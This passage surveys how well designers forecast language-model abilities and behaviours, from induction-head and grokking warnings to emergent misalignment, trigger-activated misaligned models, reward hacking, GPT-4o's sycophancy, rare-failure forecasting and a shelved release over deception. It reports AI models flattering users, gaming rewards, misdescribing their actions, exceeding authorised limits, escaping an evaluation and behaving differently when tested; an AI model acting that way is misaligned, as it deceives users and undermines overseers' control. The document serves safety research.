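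A designer could therefore train a small network and use it to predict which points of grammar a larger one will have learned when it reaches a given overall accuracy. This probably works only for fairly similar networks. Models that predict each word from counts of short word sequences had different strengths from the neural networks, even at the same overall accuracy. The neural networks' scores also correlated only loosely with people's (below 0.5).

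By contrast, networks in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial task learned the outputs in a different order with each seed. Those outputs were equally complicated, so chance could easily determine which came first. Points of grammar presumably differ in how common they are and how much sentence structure they involve, which would favour the same ones in every run. However, Choshen and colleagues' correlations compare relative scores, so a designer cannot use them to predict at which step a network will learn a particular point.

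### The timing of an ability

Some forecasts of when a network will learn something use only information available before training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint by Howe (2026), reports that Aoyama and Wilcox use the batch size, the length of the training sequences and statistics about pairs of tokens to predict when induction heads will form. Their formula gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings. Howe tried to forecast each run separately by watching for an earlier event inside the network.

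Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on a previous-token head. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated sequences, changing only the random seed, and measured how strongly each network attended to the previous token. An alarm went off when this measure reached 0.10. The networks became good at copying repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, a median of 975 steps after the alarm. Networks with earlier alarms almost always gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means the same order.

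An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, when the jump was already beginning. Howe used 15 of the runs to turn the internal alarm into a forecast with a window 300 steps wide, and the other 15 runs all gained the ability within their windows. A guess of step 6,500 for every run would have been off by at most 900 steps. The settings had already largely fixed the timing, and the alarm made the prediction considerably more precise.

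Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new networks. With a wider network and less repetition in the language, all ten runs fell within their forecast windows. With a different artificial language, nine of ten did. Howe also trained networks that could not gain the ability, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none set off the alarm.

Howe then tested the rule with a language designed to break it, in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads could now form for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. A revised alarm, which also requires the first signs of copying in the network's behaviour, did not go off in any of those runs. In ten runs that did gain the ability, the revised alarm correctly predicted the order in which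 they gained it, and went off a median of 1,900 steps beforehand.

The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. The final rule therefore multiplies the step of the alarm by 1.19, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 would give a forecast of step 5,950 and a window from 5,550 to 6,800, about four times as wide as the original window. The rule passed a third blind test, on five runs with a new learning rate.

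These tests are careful but cover only one ability in small networks, and Howe does not claim that the method would work for the largest language models. Researchers know what comes before induction, but most abilities that developers worry about have no known precursor. A developer also typically trains its largest model only once, so it has no other runs to calibrate the alarm and no copies that cannot gain the ability.

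Researchers have also looked for early signs of grokking. Kataria's formula for when a network will grok uses settings chosen in advance, but Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures the network during training. The measure compares the network's internal signals for questions it has not trained on, grouped by their correct answers:

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance from a question to its own group's centre

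If the upper number stays at 4 while the lower one falls from 1 to 0.4, the ratio rises from 4 to 10. That 2.5-fold increase, measured from step 3,000, triggers Golwala's warning.

Golwala trained eight networks on multiplication modulo 97, changing only the random seed. The networks generalised after 4,200 to 5,900 steps, and the warning came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier, or 950 on average. A warning based on the weight norm, which is prominent in some theories of grokking, always came too late.

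The ILDR warning is a poor predictor of how much longer a network will take to generalise. In those eight runs, it came between 76% and 91% of the way to generalisation. It came at 68% in a run on division, and at only 27% in a run on combining rearrangements of five objects (step 5,400 of 20,200). All these networks eventually generalised, so the comparison can't show how often the warning is a false alarm. This is a serious gap because one of Howe's own measures for grokking at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then raised false alarms on new runs.

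### What a forecaster must already know

A forecast made before training can influence whether a developer builds a model, while a warning during training can only prompt the developer to pause, run more tests or change course. The methods also differ in how much someone must know about an ability before trying to predict it.

| Method | When it gives an answer | What someone must already know about the ability |
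|---|---|---|
| Scaling law for loss | Before training | Nothing, but it predicts no particular ability |
| OpenAI's forecast of pass rates | Before training | A test that smaller models sometimes pass |
| Du and colleagues' loss threshold | Before training | A test, and the loss at which other models began to improve on it |
| Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method | Before training | A test, and examples to fine-tune on |
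| Choshen and colleagues' order of learning | Before training | A set of tests, and a similar network's results on them |
| Howe's alarm | During training | A test, and which part of the network forms first |
| Golwala's ILDR warning | During training | The correct answers to questions outside the training data |

Every method for predicting an ability requires a test for it, so someone must think of the ability first. This seriously limits prediction for language models, because people can type almost anything into them. Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of competence may go unnoticed, even after training, until someone tries the right input. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that they could get the game to discuss any subject by giving it suitable inputs.

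## How well do designers anticipate the behaviour of a finished model?

A language model that can flatter people or write insecure code may do so rarely or constantly. Tests of ability can't show how often, so developers have to predict or measure behaviour separately. They foresee some of it, find some by testing the finished model, and learn about the rest only after release.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

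Fine-tuning produced one of the biggest surprises. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, which covers the version of the study in *Nature*, reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. In an exchange that opens Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asks for three philosophical thoughts, and the model replies that AIs are superior to humans and should rule the world. The newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 50% of the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

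Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, and "emergent" refers to its unexpected spread, not to a jump between model sizes. The team found the effect by chance and was surprised by it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

The flawed answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself. Matched controls in the original study did not show the effect, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison across more subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in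 any of the areas, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Testing can miss the problem altogether if the tester doesn't know what triggers it. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The Decoder reports that these models behaved normally without the trigger but were strongly misaligned when it was present.

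It is less clear how often ordinary fine-tuning would cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people instead of deliberately bad synthetic answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The misalignment was also easy to reverse in their experiments. After training on insecure code, 200 good examples were enough to suppress it.

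### Did the behaviour change suddenly?

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a much simpler set-up. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition that changes a layer's weights by the product of two lists of numbers. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes its main finding as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states. Some of this abruptness might come from the adapter itself, since a network that multiplies two weights together can also change little at first and then change suddenly during training.

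Rao and colleagues tried to repeat the result with Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect a sudden change, they compared the adapter's weights at each step with those five steps earlier and five steps later. If the weights are moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. If the weights reverse direction, the cosine is +1. The measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, even though safe advice had quickly made the model behave well again. A sharp turn in the weights is therefore not a reliable sign that behaviour is changing.

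The same experiments show that a superficial feature of the data can easily mislead researchers. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model so thoroughly that further risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

The scoring may also exaggerate how sudden the change is. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent. As with exact-match scoring, a steady decline in the ratings could therefore look like a sudden increase in misaligned answers.

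### Explaining the surprise afterwards

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas, the kinds of character that a model has learned to imitate. They separated GPT-4o's internal signals into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad answers. From the 1,000 most promising, they selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They call the most influential feature a toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

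This suggests that the model had already learned about such characters from its original training text, and that bad advice made it imitate them more. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four publicly available models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

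Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation and argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal signals for the training prompts and averaged them to find a centre. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that centre:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the prompt's signals and the centre

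After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation with distance from the centre averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, but was close to zero for the original models. When the researchers instead instructed a model to act evil, distance made no difference. Changing the format of the training examples, such as from advice to code with the same content, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

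The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer that gave the best result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that signals recorded before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would be affected.

The two explanations may be compatible, since a persona feature could control the harmful answers while being more active for prompts that resemble the training data. But one of Li and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with a single persona shared by all misaligned models. In a model trained on insecure code, a direction in the internal signals seemed to control misalignment. When they removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned.

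The distance measure uses signals from before fine-tuning, but the researchers who tested it already knew that emergent misalignment existed and what kind of data caused it. Their tests therefore don't show that anyone could have predicted the original result. The measure is more useful for estimating which questions a known problem will affect than for discovering a new one.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

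Developers also shape behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reward hacking, the model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking. Presumably training gave some credit for searching, and the model could get that credit by opening the browser to do a sum.

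The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 involved a less obvious mistake with rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model so eager to please that it validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

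Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the two count equally, training favours the flattering answer, which averages 0.75 against 0.70. As in Samuel's checkers program, changing how much each factor counts can reverse the choice.

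OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI launched the update because of positive results from users, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and on 28 April the company began to restore the previous version.

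People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but nobody had written a test for it that could stop a launch. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect flattery. The expert testers gave the most informative warning, but it was vague, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let problems with behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement.

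### Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

Testing can miss some failures because they are rare. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests will miss the failure about 90% of the time. Over a billion requests, the failure would happen about 100,000 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from tests in which nothing has gone wrong. For each request, they calculate the probability p that the model will produce the unwanted output. This can be far below one in a million, but they can often compute it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token. They convert it to a score that rises with the risk:

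ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest requests, the share S that scores above ψ roughly follows

log S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of causing the failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a one in ten chance.

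The researchers tested this forecasting method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error over that range was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

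Most of these forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The researchers also tested uses in which nobody was trying to misuse the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made a misaligned answer more likely than not. A model's answer to such a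 question may not match what it would do in a real situation.

All these forecasts assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of a similar kind, using 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict results for the other 70%, but the researchers divided the set at random, so the two parts were likely to be similar. After release, people trying to get around a model's safeguards change their requests when the first ones fail. As with forecasts of abilities, someone must also think of the unwanted output before forecasting it.

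### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to forecast a wider range of behaviour by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations with the current model from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the number of cases it finds is the forecast. After release, they run the same check on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

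The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, such as disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools. The researchers also applied the method retrospectively to earlier GPT-5 models. Overall, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

The simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Among comparable kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on the overall measure. When rates changed substantially,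 it was closer in 8 of 11 cases, but developers learn which rates have changed only after release.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, rather than from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to copy because a search or file edit depends on things outside the conversation.

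Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for models to recognise, which matters because they can often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently in one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it answered yes for about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so adversarial testing is still necessary for rare but serious failures. The method also simulates only one reply at a time, and old conversations may not show how people will use a model with new abilities.

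### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

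OpenAI evidently foresaw that such behaviour was possible, since it tested for it. Earlier incidents had made the risk hard to overlook. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the company's agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Testing can therefore affect outsiders too, if developers fail to contain the model.

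As far as these reports show, OpenAI did not foresee that this model would do worse than the one before it. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within permitted limits. That explanation is plausible but tentative. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI had yet to investigate the root cause, though it still planned to use the same base model for later versions. The testing worked much better than it had for the GPT-4o update, because the company measured the behaviour before release and acted on the result.

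### Are surprises over-reported?

Cases like these are a poor guide to how often designers are wrong. A model that behaves as expected rarely makes the news, and researchers have less reason to publish a result that everyone predicted. To estimate the error rate fairly, researchers would need to list their predictions in advance and report every result.

Williams and colleagues come close to this. They fixed their forecasts for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, and reported both failures and successes. They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 0.003%, and their later check found none. Across the GPT-5 releases they studied, from August 2025 to March 2026, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind that they knew of in ChatGPT conversations. The study is not fully independent, since OpenAI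 was assessing its own models, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts used a method that had been changed after that model's release.

These results partly support the objection. Large surprises seem uncommon for familiar kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. However, many of the successful forecasts required little understanding of the model, because assuming no change worked about as well.

The list also contains only behaviour that somebody had already thought to measure. A similar study of GPT-4o in April 2025, using the tests OpenAI then had, could have found every forecast accurate and still missed the sycophancy. The main study left out coding agents and business customers, so its reassuring results do not cover the kind of system involved in the Hugging Face incident.
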